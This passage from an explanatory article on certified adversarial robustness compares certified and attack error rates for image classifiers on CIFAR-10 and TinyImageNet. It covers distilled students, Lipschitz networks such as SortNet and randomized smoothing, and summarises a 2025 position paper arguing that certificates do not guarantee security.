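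Clean accuracy drops the most. Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student with its teacher and measured attack error with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Clean error: teacher | Clean error: student | Attack error: teacher | Attack error: student | Certified error: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.33% | 20.79% | 27.59% | 31.61% | 34.92% |
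| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.45% | 46.31% | 58.01% | 63.31% | 64.16% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 53.22% | 59.94% | 66.84% | 68.86% | 71.81% |

The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any of the teachers, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The students are certifiable, but at 8/255 the student's error on clean images is nearly 20 percentage points higher than the teacher's. A better verifier could lower this student's certified error by less than one point, because its attack error is already that close. Any large improvement at this radius has to come from a different network or training method.

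### Networks with built-in limits

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a known limit on how quickly its outputs can change. If no logit can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, an attack of size ε lowers the margin by at most 2ε. A single ordinary pass through the network is therefore enough to certify any image with a margin above 2ε, without relaxation or search.

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, gets this property by building its neurons from ℓ∞ distances instead of weighted sums and ReLUs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it has a certified error of 59.61% and a clean error of 45.16%, so the dataset does not prevent networks from improving on the ReLU networks' certified error of about 64%. At smaller radii its certified errors are much higher than theirs, at 43.06% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 81.82% on TinyImageNet. Randomized smoothing, which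 classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, works with almost any network, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certified prediction may still be wrong, so adversarial examples can have certificates too. They conclude that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

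Wong and Kolter's detection argument shows that if an attacker starts from a correctly classified image and changes it by at most ε, the result can't be both misclassified and certified at radius ε. The argument needs both conditions, and real systems may meet neither. The best networks for radius 2/255 still misclassify about a fifth of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and an attacker can exceed the certified radius.

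An attacker can also make changes that are small under a different distance measure from the certified one. A Euclidean certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 protects against an ℓ∞ change of only about 2/255. Rotating or shifting an image usually changes it by more than either a Euclidean or an ℓ∞ certificate covers.

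Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, because they reveal where searching for adversarial examples would be futile. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution matters mainly when the network's weights are secret, since an attacker who has them can compute the certificates anyway.

Their broader worry is "security theater". A company that hears its model has a guarantee may stop monitoring it or neglect other defences. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect overconfidence to undo the benefit. They also reject the idea that researchers can leave communication to others while the methods are still at the research stage. They base their prediction of overconfidence on how researchers describe certificates and on a comparison with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee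 can be used as advertising. They offer no cases in which a certificate led a company to lower its defences.

Much of the criticism concerns what people infer from a certificate, and precisely stating the radius, the norm and the share of images covered would address it. The mismatch between ℓp balls and real attacks is harder to address, but it also affects adversarial training, which uses the same balls and offers no proof even inside them.
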